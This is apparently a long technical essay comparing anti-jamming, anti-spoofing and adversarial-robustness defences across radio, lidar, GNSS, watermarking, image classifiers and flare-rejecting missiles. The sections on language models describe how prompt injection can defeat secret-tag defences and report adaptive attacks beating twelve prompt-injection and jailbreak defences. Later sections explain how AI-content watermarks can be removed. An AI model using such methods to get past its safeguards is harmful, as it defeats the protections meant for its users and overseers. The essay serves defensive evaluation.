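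The neural network can sometimes find a car even in scattered false points. In simulations by Sato and colleagues, a fake car fooled five network designs 80 to 100 per cent of the time without random timing, and 16 to 34 per cent of the time on average with it. But when they trained one of these designs on different collections of driving data, the attack's average success rate under random timing ranged from 10 to 100 per cent. The most easily fooled versions could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which helps them detect real cars that are half hidden but also helps the attacker.

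Random timing does even less against an attacker who wants to hide something. He can fire a million pulses a second without knowing the schedule, and the lidar records one of them as the echo, which moves the real point to a random distance. This noise jamming removed 80 per cent of the points in the affected sector of one lidar with random timing. In an outdoor test, five real cars disappeared from a detector's output for more than ten seconds.

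### A code with about five values

A lidar has to mark its pulses to reject the flood. The Hesai XT32 sends them in pairs, varies the gap within each pair, and accepts only a returning pair with the right gap. The flood removed 2 per cent of the XT32's points, and in simulated drives the car never hit the obstacle.

The protection lasted until the attack changed. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reasoned that a dense enough stream of pulses must contain a pair with the right gap. If the lidar tolerates an error of $T_\alpha$ and the attacker's pulses are $T_A$ apart, he succeeds with probability

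$$\min\left(1, \frac{T_\alpha}{T_A}\right)$$

They estimated the XT32's tolerance at 42 nanoseconds. At a million pulses a second, the formula gives a probability of 4 per cent, close to the 2 per cent in the earlier test. At 24 million, it gives 100 per cent. A laser firing that fast overheats and loses power, so they fired only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide, and the laser rested about 97 per cent of the time. The attack removed 96 per cent of the points in the target area on the XT32 and all of them on the AT128, another lidar with marked pulses.

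The XT32's gap varies between 250 and 450 nanoseconds. With a tolerance of 42 nanoseconds, that range holds about five distinguishable gaps, which in spread-spectrum terms is a multiplicity factor of about 7 dB, compared with 43 dB for the civil GPS signal. The principle transfers from radio to lidar, but the code in this product is far too short.

The attack also worked in road tests. With the AT128 on a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, the detector always found a pedestrian 50 to 70 metres away without the attack and never did with it. The results at shorter range are hard to interpret, because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack. Against a lidar with random timing but no marked pulses, the simpler flood hid the pedestrian at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, its braking distance at that speed.

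A longer code would shorten the range, because eye-safety rules cap the laser's total power. Splitting one measurement into $N$ pulses leaves each with $1/N$ of the power and cuts the range to roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its original value, so four pulses would halve it. In *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) use only two pulses and also randomise their relative strength. Both pulses lose the same fraction of their power on the way, so the ratio between them stays the same. In an indoor test with a pedestrian at 40 metres, 73 per cent of points remained under the flood, compared with none without the marking. They applied the strength check afterwards, to recordings made at two laser settings, and tested only the original flood, so it is still unknown whether the scheme withstands the faster, adaptive version.

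*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) recovers the true echoes without a code. A spoofer's beam is wider than the lidar and puts the same pulses into all the receivers listening at that moment, whereas real echoes differ from one receiver to the next. A network trained to spot this difference restored 92 per cent of jammed vehicles in stationary tests and 73 per cent in driving tests.

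### Echoes that carry the right code

An attacker can also return the sensor's own signal, complete with its secret marking. Against a pulsed lidar, a relay of this kind can only add delay, so the false object always appears farther away than the relay. Car radars lack even this protection. Most transmit a chirp, a tone whose frequency rises at a steady rate $k$. An echo from distance $d$ arrives late, by which time the transmitted tone has climbed by

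$$f = \frac{2kd}{c}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, and the radar calculates the distance from this difference. A device that reflects the chirp with its frequency shifted by $f_s$ changes the apparent distance by $c f_s/2k$, in either direction.

Moon, Park and Kim (2020) proposed *BlueFMCW*, a radar that hops randomly between starting frequencies, and in their simulations it suppressed both interference and spoofing. This should stop an attacker who generates his own chirps. But the starting frequency doesn't appear in the formula, so a reflected chirp hops with the radar and still produces a false distance. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes a working reflector that needs no synchronisation with its target. Varying $k$ at random would at least make the false distance unpredictable, but changing a chirp's bandwidth or duration also affects how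 finely or how often the radar measures (*Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, 2022).

### Signed navigation messages

Civil GPS satellites use public spreading codes and send messages that carry no proof of origin. A forger can therefore falsify both the satellite's stated orbit and the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite. The European Commission (2025) reports that some users, including aircraft, experience daily position errors of hundreds of kilometres, particularly around the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East.

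A shared secret key is a poor remedy for a public service. Every receiver would have to contain it, and anyone who extracted it from one could deceive all the others. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, uses a delay instead. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) computes a short authentication code from each message and a key that the system hasn't yet published. The satellites broadcast the message and code first and the key later. The receiver recomputes the code and compares. By then the key is no use to a forger, because receivers reject new messages that rely on it. To show that the key itself is genuine, each one leads back to its predecessor through a function $H$ that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse:

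$$K_{i-1} = H(K_i)$$

Receiver and satellite therefore need no shared secret, but the receiver's clock must be roughly correct. If an attacker can set that clock back far enough, the receiver will treat a published key as still secret. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) describes three attacks that exploit the receiver's clock, one that replays old messages and two that forge new ones.

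The check also covers only the message. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) explains that a spoofer can pass it by retransmitting authentic data with altered timing. One microsecond of extra delay adds 300 metres to the apparent distance from a satellite. Galileo therefore plans a second service that authenticates the spreading code used to measure distance. This service was not yet available when OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025, and the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes its critical parts as completing qualification. OSNMA is also due to cover GPS navigation data, according to the Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). These measures add no processing gain, so a jammer needs no more power than before to overpower the signal.

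### A tag that a language model has to respect

The developer of a language-model application controls part of the text that the model receives, and can mark it as trusted. *FATH* (2024) does this with tags made by a hash function, which turns a secret key and other data into a string that nobody can predict without the key. The application tells the model to answer every instruction it finds and to label its answer to the user's instruction with the secret tag. An ordinary program then passes on only the answer that carries the tag. In tests on Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, this protected better than earlier defences based on the wording of the prompt. Both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

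A random 128-bit tag has about $3\times10^{38}$ possible values, so an attacker who plants instructions in a web page won't guess it, but he may not need to. A correlation receiver suppresses signals without the code by arithmetic, and a signature check compares two numbers and rejects the message if they differ. A language model computes its answer from the tag and the attacker's text together, and only its training and the prompt make it likely to treat them differently. FATH ends with a program that enforces the tag, but the model's output determines which answer gets it. An injected instruction can therefore pass the check by causing the model to put the tag on the wrong answer or to reveal it.

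The secret here is as good as a radio's, and the defender correctly applies it at the sender. The weak point is the receiver, because the model can't be guaranteed to reject input that lacks the secret. A developer could get that guarantee for a particular command by having a program outside the model verify a signature before carrying it out, but this would not protect the model's reading of a document.

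### Hiding a code in a picture

A watermark is a hidden mark that shows where a picture or text came from. Ingemar Cox and three colleagues based theirs directly on spread spectrum in *Secure Spread Spectrum Watermarking for Multimedia* (1997). They broke an image down into wave patterns, took the 1,000 strongest, and changed the strength $v_i$ of each by a small random fraction:

$$v_i' = v_i(1 + 0.1\,x_i)$$

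The secret code is a set of numbers $x_i$ drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. To test a suspect copy, the owner compares it with the original, extracts an estimate $x^*$ of the code, and computes the correlation $x^*\cdot x/\|x^*\|$. The result is typically between −1 and 1 for an unrelated picture and about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 32, for an intact copy. With a threshold of 6, the chance of a false alarm is about one in a billion.

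An attacker who doesn't know the code can add noise, but bringing the correlation down from 32 to 6 takes about 27 times the watermark's power. That much noise changes each of the 1,000 strengths by around half and visibly damages the picture. If he knows the code, he can subtract the watermark. He can also crop or rotate the picture, which misaligns the picture and the code much as a timing error does in radio, and the owner must then realign the copy with the original.

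### Codes in the generator's own randomness

A generator is a better place for the code because it already uses random numbers. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, replace those numbers with codewords that look random to anyone without the key. The output keeps its usual quality, and whoever has the key can still recognise the codeword after some damage. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) describes the generator as a noisy channel that corrupts the randomness it uses, so the detector does the same job as a radio receiver, recognising a known code through noise.

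For text, suppose a model is choosing between two words and gives the first a probability of 60 per cent. If the next codeword bit is 1, the program raises that probability to 100 per cent, and if the bit is 0, the program lowers it to 20 per cent. The two bits are equally likely, so the first word still appears 60 per cent of the time. But if the model gives the first word a probability of 99 per cent, the bit can only move it between 98 and 100 per cent, and almost nothing about the code can be recovered from the text. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) is about this problem.

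An image generator of the diffusion type starts from a list of random numbers, the latent, and the codeword can determine their signs. The detector estimates the latent from the finished picture, as *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains, and reads the signs back. In the construction that *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) analyses, the key is a long list of small groups of positions, and every codeword has an even number of 1s in each group. If damage flips each bit with probability $p$, a group of $t$ positions still passes with probability

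$$\frac{1 + (1-2p)^t}{2}$$

When 30 per cent of bits are flipped, 53.2 per cent of three-bit groups pass, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Over 16,000 groups, that excess is eight standard deviations, so the detector still finds the mark. At 40 per cent flipped, the excess shrinks to one standard deviation and the detector can no longer find it.

Small groups survive damage well but are easier to discover. A latent of 16,384 numbers contains only about $7\times10^{11}$ possible groups of three, so an attacker who can collect enough marked pictures and estimate their latents could test them all by computer.

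Removing the mark can be easier still. Random noise needs more than nine times the latent's power to flip 40 per cent of the signs. But an attacker who can estimate the latent can change only the numbers closest to zero, which need the smallest change to flip sign. Flipping the 40 per cent nearest zero takes about 3.5 per cent of the latent's power, or 24 dB less than noise. This estimate assumes that the detector reads only the signs and that the attacker can change the latent precisely, both of which favour the attacker. *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (2025) addresses attacks on this family of watermarks and defences against them.

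A possible remedy is for the generator's operator to rotate the latent in a secret way before making the picture. The attacker then no longer knows which changes flip the signs, and his perturbation works no better than noise. Unlike a secret key inside a linear classifier, this rotation doesn't cancel out, because the operator applies it before anyone else sees the picture. Even so, an attacker can remove all of the code from a text by having another model rewrite it, if that model chooses every word afresh.

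### Why a street sign is different

For a secret to protect a signal in this way, the defender has to insert it before the attacker adds anything, and the receiver has to check for it with a fixed calculation. Instruction tags meet only the first requirement. A camera pointed at a street sign fails even the first, because it is a passive sensor, which records light it did not send. Sunlight reflects from the sign and from an attacker's sticker in the same way, and neither reflection carries a secret.

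A camera flash that flickers in a secret pattern would help against someone who projects a false image onto the sign, because the projected light wouldn't follow the pattern. It wouldn't help against the sticker, which reflects the coded light just as the sign does. Similarly, a lidar with a perfect code would still detect a cardboard car and measure its distance correctly. Shoukry and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can't alter the object being measured.

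The road authority could print a digitally signed code on each sign. A car could check the signature without an image classifier, and an attacker with a sticker could spoil the code but not forge a valid one. An attacker could still photograph a genuine sign and put up a copy on another road, so the signature would also have to cover the sign's location, and the car would need a trustworthy reading of its own position to compare with it.

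## Adaptive jammers and adaptive attacks: designing for the worst case

Engineers usually judge a defence by testing it, and the result depends on what they assume the enemy will do. Random noise is the easiest interference to produce in a laboratory, but a real jammer can choose where and when to transmit, and someone attacking a classifier can redesign his perturbation once he learns of the defence. A defence that does very well against noise may be nearly useless against either attacker. For radio, a short calculation shows how large the difference is.

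### A jammer that chooses its part of the band

Suppose a frequency-hopping link moves to a new frequency for every bit and sends the bit as one of two tones. The receiver measures the energy at both tones and picks the stronger. Let $x$ be the energy of a bit divided by the jammer's power per hertz when the jammer spreads its power evenly over the whole band. The error rate is then

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-x/2}$$

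This falls steeply as the signal gets stronger. An error rate of one in 100,000 needs an $x$ of 21.6, or 13.4 dB.

Now let the jammer put the same total power into a fraction $r$ of the band. Only a fraction $r$ of the bits land there, but they meet interference $1/r$ times as dense, so their ratio drops from $x$ to $rx$. If the receiver's own noise is negligible, all the other bits get through, and the error rate becomes

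$$P(r) = \frac{r}{2}\,e^{-rx/2}$$

A jammer that covers too much of the band hits many bits too weakly to matter. One that covers too little hits few bits, and with more power than it needs. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise for the jammer, $r = 2/x$ (as long as $x$ is above 2), and an error rate of

$$P_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{e\,x} \approx \frac{0.37}{x}$$

At 13.4 dB, the jammer causes the most errors by covering 9 per cent of the band. The error rate is then 1.7 per cent, 1,700 times what a test with full-band noise would show. To get back to one error in 100,000, the link needs an $x$ of about 36,800, or 45.7 dB, which takes 1,700 times the transmitter power.

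The exponential has disappeared from the formula, so extra power now helps much less. Against full-band noise, doubling the power would reduce one error in 100,000 to about one in five billion. Against the worst-case jammer it only halves the error rate. (At 45.7 dB the jammer's best choice is about 1/18,000 of the band, so a link with fewer channels than that would need somewhat less power.)

### Coding and interleaving

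The link is so vulnerable because each bit depends on a single hop. The simplest remedy is to send every bit on several hops, with the same total energy, and let the receiver take a majority vote. With three hops, the jammer must corrupt at least two. If each hop fails with probability $p$, the bit fails with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$, which is far smaller than $p$ when $p$ is small. Splitting the energy $m$ ways raises the worst-case $p$ to $m/(ex)$, but the vote reduces the bit error rate by more than the split increases it.

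| Hops per bit | Ratio needed for one error in 100,000 | Jammer's best share of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.7 dB | 0.005% |
| 3 | 27.8 dB | 1% |
| 5 | 22.6 dB | 5.5% |
| 9 | 19.3 dB | 21% |

Repetition over nine hops recovers 26 of the 32 dB that the link lost to the adaptive jammer. Repetition is a crude code, and better codes recover more with the same redundancy. As the right-hand column shows, coding works because it removes most of the advantage the jammer gets from concentrating its power, so the jammer has to spread its power out again.

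The nine-hop link does worse than the uncoded link against full-band noise, needing 16.6 dB rather than 13.4 dB, because the receiver makes a separate decision on each weak hop. An engineer who tested both links only against full-band noise would choose the uncoded link, which fails in service.

The table is based on the assumption that the jammer's chance of hitting each hop is independent of the others. Many real links send a hundred or more bits on every hop, so one jammed hop ruins a long run of neighbouring bits, and a code that can repair scattered errors may fail to repair these. The sender can prevent this by interleaving, which means sending the bits in a shuffled order so that the bits of any one codeword travel on different hops. When the receiver restores the order, the errors from a jammed hop are spread over many codewords, each of which loses only a bit or two. Interleaving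 adds delay, since the receiver has to wait for all the hops before it can decode.

A jammer can also concentrate its power in short, strong pulses. *Advanced coding schemes against jamming in telecommand links* (2013) studies this tactic on a direct-sequence link and recommends the same remedy, interleaving the symbols before transmission. Most error-correcting codes assume a channel without memory, in which errors occur independently. If pulses cover a fraction $\rho$ of the symbols, then after the receiver restores the order, each symbol has a probability $\rho$ of being noisier than usual.

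### Jammers that listen first

A follower jammer listens for each hop, finds its frequency and transmits there. It doesn't need to know the hopping code, but the signal has to travel from the sender to the jammer, and the jamming from there to the receiver. If this route is 30 kilometres longer than the direct one, the jamming arrives 100 microseconds after the signal, even if the jammer reacts instantly.

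The jamming arrives 100 microseconds after each hop begins, so this jammer misses every hop once the rate exceeds 10,000 a second. At 20,000 hops a second, each hop lasts 50 microseconds, and the receiver has already changed frequency when the jamming arrives. At 100 hops a second, each hop lasts 10 milliseconds, and the jamming covers 99 per cent of it. If a jammer is close to the straight line between the two stations, its signal has almost no extra distance to travel, and the delay comes almost entirely from its reaction time.

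A repeater jammer records the signal, usually in a digital memory, and plays it back. The copy carries the right code without the jammer having to break it, but it arrives late. With chips of about a microsecond, as in civil GPS, a detour of more than 300 metres puts the copy over one chip behind. A receiver that has already locked on to the direct signal then suppresses the copy like other interference, but one still searching may lock on to the copy instead. A repeater aimed at a radar, like a relay aimed at a pulsed lidar, can only add delay. To create a false aircraft closer than itself, the repeater has to replay an earlier pulse, which a radar can reject if it changes its code with every pulse.

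Propagation delay does not protect a classifier in this way. Its weights may stay the same for months, and a road sign looks much the same from one day to the next. An attacker can take a week to compute a perturbation on their own machines, test it against a substitute model, print it and put it up. They can also use expectation over transformation to prepare for all the possible choices of a defense that, like frequency hopping, makes a new random choice for each input.

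### Defences that only hid the gradient

Attacks on classifiers usually follow the slope of the error, called the gradient. A defence can make the gradient useless without making the model more robust. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network processes it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an ordinary attack no direction to follow. The perturbations that mislead the network still exist, and an attacker can search for them by replacing the rounding with a smooth function when computing the gradient.

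An attack without a useful direction does little better than random noise, so almost any defence can look good when tested against one.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted and that were supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on hidden or distorted gradients, and they defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially. One of the other two was a form of adversarial training proposed by Aleksander Madry and colleagues.

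Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers, but their tests often missed attacks that worked. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and three colleagues re-examined thirteen newer defences and got past all of them, although most of the original papers had attempted adaptive tests. Researchers find it hard to attack their own defence wholeheartedly, and designing an attack takes a different skill from building a defence.

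### Twelve defences for language models

The same thing happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of the model. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. They had typically tested with a fixed list of known attack texts or a general-purpose search program not designed for the particular defence.

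Nasr and colleagues used programs that generate an attack, measure how well it works and improve it. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to succeed. The right-hand column gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| How the defence works | Defence | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
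| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check | MELON | 95% |

In the twelfth case, Data Sentinel, they instead measured how well the hijacked model performed the attacker's task, and it did about as well as an undefended one. For comparison, the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against the two prompt-wording defences in the first row, and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. The researchers used different tasks for different defences, so the table doesn't rank them.

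MELON and Data Sentinel both depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the outside text. Attacks developed without any knowledge of this check succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and knowing about it raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, to 95 per cent.

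The team ran an online contest with over 500 participants, who together found a successful attack for every case in a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. For images, a gradient-following algorithm that needs little compute beats any human, so language-model defences are harder to test than image defences. An engineer can calculate the jammer's best tactic against the hopping link and design for it, but nobody can calculate the most damaging text for a language model. When a defence passes even a good test, the result shows only that the testers didn't find that text.

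Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be beaten at all, so their study shows little about how much an attack needs. They accept that a detector that can be beaten by a long search may still stop a casual attacker, and they consider detectors useful for that reason.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training puts the adaptive attacker inside the training process. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the usual formula:

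$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

In the inner problem, the attacker takes a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$ and looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that maximizes the error $L$. In the outer problem, the defender adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimize that worst-case error, averaged over all pictures. The attacker moves second and knows $\theta$, so the defender gets no benefit from secrecy.

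Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it by taking ten steps of 2/255 along the gradient. After each step, it moves any pixel that has exceeded the limit back to it. It then trains on the result and repeats the process with the next pictures. This method works when a fixed collection of adversarial examples doesn't, because the attack changes whenever the network does. Nasr and colleagues say the three trained defences in their table failed because they lacked such a loop.

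According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step attack multiplies the computation in each round of training by nine. They trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, whose real training set has 50,000. Training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, and the model classified 74 per cent of the test images correctly under attack.

They also trained many smaller models to measure how robustness grows with network size and the amount and quality of data. The fitted curves level off at around 90 per cent. They estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Better algorithms could change that, since the curves describe only the methods tested.

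Human performance was also about 90 per cent. In a small study, people looked at the altered pictures that had fooled the best model, and the researchers estimated that roughly a tenth of all altered pictures no longer matched their original label. For instance, one picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse. Changes that people barely notice are enough to fool an ordinary network, but to fool a robust one, the attacker has to start changing what the picture shows. For pictures that no longer match their label, the test's "correct" answer is arguably wrong, and no classifier should be expected to give it.

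### The best figures in 2026

*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, compares robust image classifiers using AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, some of which follow the gradient and some of which don't. In a large study, AutoAttack improved on almost all the evaluations in the original publications, which in this field means that it fooled the models more often. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 models on four of its lists and compared them with ordinary networks. These were the most robust models in July 2026:

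| Pictures | Perturbation budget | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary network, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | total length 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10 but sorts them into a hundred categories. The last column matters because papers on robustness seldom report what an ordinary network would have scored. Some of the difference comes from design, since the best ordinary networks are built differently. Compared with ordinary networks of matching design, robust ImageNet models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. A company that used a robust model would lose this accuracy on unaltered pictures even if it expected few attacks.

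Models from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) hold all four records on these lists, which include no model newer than 2024. *MeanSparse* starts with networks that others had already trained adversarially and adds a small step before each activation function, the component that makes a layer's response nonlinear. Whenever an internal value lies close to its average over the training set, the step replaces it with the average. Small variations around the average carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can exploit them. The added step raised accuracy under attack from 73.7 to 75.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 59.6 to 62.1 per cent on ImageNet, with almost no change on unaltered pictures.

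The added step has zero gradient near the average, as rounding does, so part of the gain could come from obstructing gradient-based attacks rather than from removing the weakness. The gradient-free part of AutoAttack guards against this to some extent, and the leaderboard's organisers invite outsiders to submit stronger adaptive tests.

Several papers report higher robust accuracy, but each has a problem with its testing. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a network of coupled oscillators that start in random states. It scored 76.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 against a version of AutoAttack that averages over the randomness. Accuracy dropped to 70.6 per cent when they used perturbations computed on an ordinary network. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could have used those perturbations too, so its true robust accuracy is at most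 70.6 per cent. Habibi and colleagues also conclude that the standard test had not found the worst case. Even 70.6 per cent would be remarkable for a network without adversarial training, if it holds up under further attacks.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last stage of existing robust networks with one that compares each picture with typical examples of each category. Part of the comparison depends on the network's own first guesses, so a tiny change to the input can make the result jump, which misleads gradient-based attacks. An early version seemed robust only for this reason. Wang therefore attacked smoother stand-ins for the final version, added a gradient-free attack and took the lowest accuracy as the result. One CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack rose from 74.1 to 76.4 per cent, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 93.7 to 91.9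 per cent. The procedure is careful, but the same person designed the defence and the attack.

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, place a set of small filters in front of an ordinary ImageNet network and report 74.3 per cent at 4/255, well above the leaderboard's 62.1. The two figures aren't comparable, because the attacker in that test knew everything about the network but nothing about the filters. Only the separate tests against an attacker who knows about the filters could show whether the defence is better. The approach does address the right problem. They train the filters so that the gradients through different filters point in different directions, which gives an attacker who averages over them less useful information.

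### A guarantee from random noise

All these figures could fall when somebody invents a better attack. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that no attack can break. The classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, labels them all and returns the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer can't change as long as the perturbation is shorter than

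$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and $p$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a fraction $p$ of a standard normal distribution (bell curve) lies.

The formula is easiest to understand for a flat decision boundary. Along the line from the picture to the boundary, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If 99 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the picture must lie $2.33\sigma$ from the boundary, because a bell curve has 1 per cent of its area beyond that point. An attacker who moves the picture by less than this leaves more than half the copies on the correct side. The hard part of the proof is showing that no curved boundary is worse than a flat one.

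With noise of 0.5 and a probability of 0.99, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.16$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who spreads that length evenly can move each one by

$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.003$$

On the usual scale from 0 to 255, this is about three quarters of a grey level. If the attacker concentrates the change instead, the guarantee covers turning one colour value from zero to full brightness (a length of 1) but not two (a length of 1.41), so it does not protect against a sticker.

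The noise has a typical length of $0.5\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 194, which makes it about as strong as the picture. The classifier has to recognise nearly every noisy copy to guarantee robustness against a perturbation 44 dB weaker than the noise. This difference again comes from the factor of $N$.

The guarantee also takes a lot of computation, since the defender can only estimate $p$ by sampling. To be 99.9 per cent confident that $p$ is at least 0.99, the defender must label nearly 700 noisy copies and get the same answer every time. Guesmi and Shafique include randomised smoothing among the defences that an adaptive attacker can defeat, which is true for perturbations larger than the radius. Inside the radius, the theorem holds even against an attacker who knows everything, apart from the small chance that the sampling misjudged $p$.

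### Redundancy before and after the attack

Coding, smoothing and adversarial training all rely on redundancy but add it at different points. In the nine-hop link, the sender adds it by transmitting nine copies of each bit separately. The jammer can't predict where the copies will be sent, and corrupting most of them takes more power than corrupting one.

Randomised smoothing also takes a vote among noisy copies, but it makes them after the attacker has finished, so every copy contains the same perturbation. The vote averages out the noise the defender added but does not remove the attack, much as a radio receiver would gain nothing by recording a jammed bit once and replaying the recording 700 times. The guarantee comes from the classifier's ability to tolerate noise, which the copies only measure.

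Adversarial training uses redundancy that the picture already contains. The outline of a cat extends over hundreds of pixels, so an attacker who can make only small changes can't erase it, but he can easily reverse the faint patterns that ordinary networks also rely on. Training against the worst case teaches the network to depend on the outline. The lost accuracy on unaltered pictures corresponds roughly to the data rate that a radio gives up for an error-correcting code. Unlike a radio engineer, who can add redundancy against a stronger jammer by sending each bit on more hops, the designer of a classifier can't add redundancy to the object in the picture.

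## Flare rejection: a hand-built classifier in an arms race

The designer of a heat-seeking missile can't add anything to the signal the missile follows. The target aircraft carries no code for the missile to check, and its crew want the missile to follow something else. The seeker, the sensor in the missile's nose, has to pick out the aircraft from whatever infrared light arrives and ignore flares, which burn hotter than an engine and usually look brighter. The designer is therefore defending a classifier, and the aircraft's crew are attacking it. Engineers traditionally chose each of the seeker's measurements by hand, so it is fairly easy to see why each one worked and how decoys came to defeat it.

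### How a flare captures a simple seeker

*Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures* (White, 2012), a public US Navy introduction, describes an early seeker that had a single detector and formed no picture. Its telescope focused the scene onto a spinning disc called a reticle. Half of the disc had alternating clear and opaque spokes, and the other half dimmed everything evenly. A small hot spot flickered while the spokes crossed it and held steady for the rest of the turn. The timing of the flicker gave the target's direction from the centre of the view, and its strength indicated how far off-centre the target was. A motor then turned the optics to re-centre the target.

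The disc also did some simple classification. A sunlit cloud covered many spokes at once, so its light barely flickered, and an electronic filter tuned to the flicker removed the cloud's signal. The seeker therefore accepted small hot objects and rejected large ones, which excluded clouds but not flares.

When an aircraft and a flare were both in view, the seeker followed their average position, weighted by brightness. For flares, the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) is the flare's brightness divided by the aircraft's in the band the seeker detects. If J/S is 4, the seeker points four fifths of the way from the aircraft to the flare. Jackman (2011), in *Pre-emptive Infrared Countermeasures*, modelled an early seeker with a field of view 1.9 degrees wide, which is 66 metres across at 2 kilometres. At that ratio, when the flare is about 40 metres from the aircraft, the aircraft has reached the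 edge of the view and the flare is still well inside it.

The marketing director for infrared countermeasures at the defence company Northrop Grumman, quoted in Air & Space Magazine's *Infrared Countermeasures*, compares the seeker's view to looking through a soda straw. Most of these missiles can't search for a lost target in flight, so they usually miss if the aircraft leaves that view. A wider view would make it easier to keep the aircraft in sight, but it would also let in more competing infrared sources.

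According to White, a flare must outshine the aircraft to capture a seeker this way, and must reach full brightness while still close to it. It must also burn until the aircraft is out of the seeker's view, without moving away faster than the seeker can follow. The flare has to fit in a small cartridge, which in the US Navy is commonly about 15 centimetres long and less than 4 across. An object that small can be bright enough only if it is extremely hot. A flare that works well against a simple seeker is therefore hot, brightens suddenly and soon separates from the aircraft. A better seeker can look for each of these properties.

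### Sudden brightening and odd motion

A flare usually reaches its peak in less than a second, so a seeker can monitor the total infrared light and treat a fast enough rise as a sign that a flare has appeared. White considers this sign too weak to identify a decoy on its own, but good enough to switch on other checks.

Jackman describes two things a seeker might do next. It can stop tracking, turn its optics forward along the aircraft's path for a set time, and resume tracking once the flare should have dropped out of view. Or it can stop tracking and hold the rate of turn it had before the flare appeared. Both methods rely on the aircraft continuing to fly roughly as before.

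Decoy designers responded with flares that brighten slowly. These can work at longer range, but at short range a slow flare may leave the seeker's view before it outshines the aircraft. Imitating an aircraft therefore makes the flare somewhat less useful, and White recommends slow flares only in combination with other decoys.

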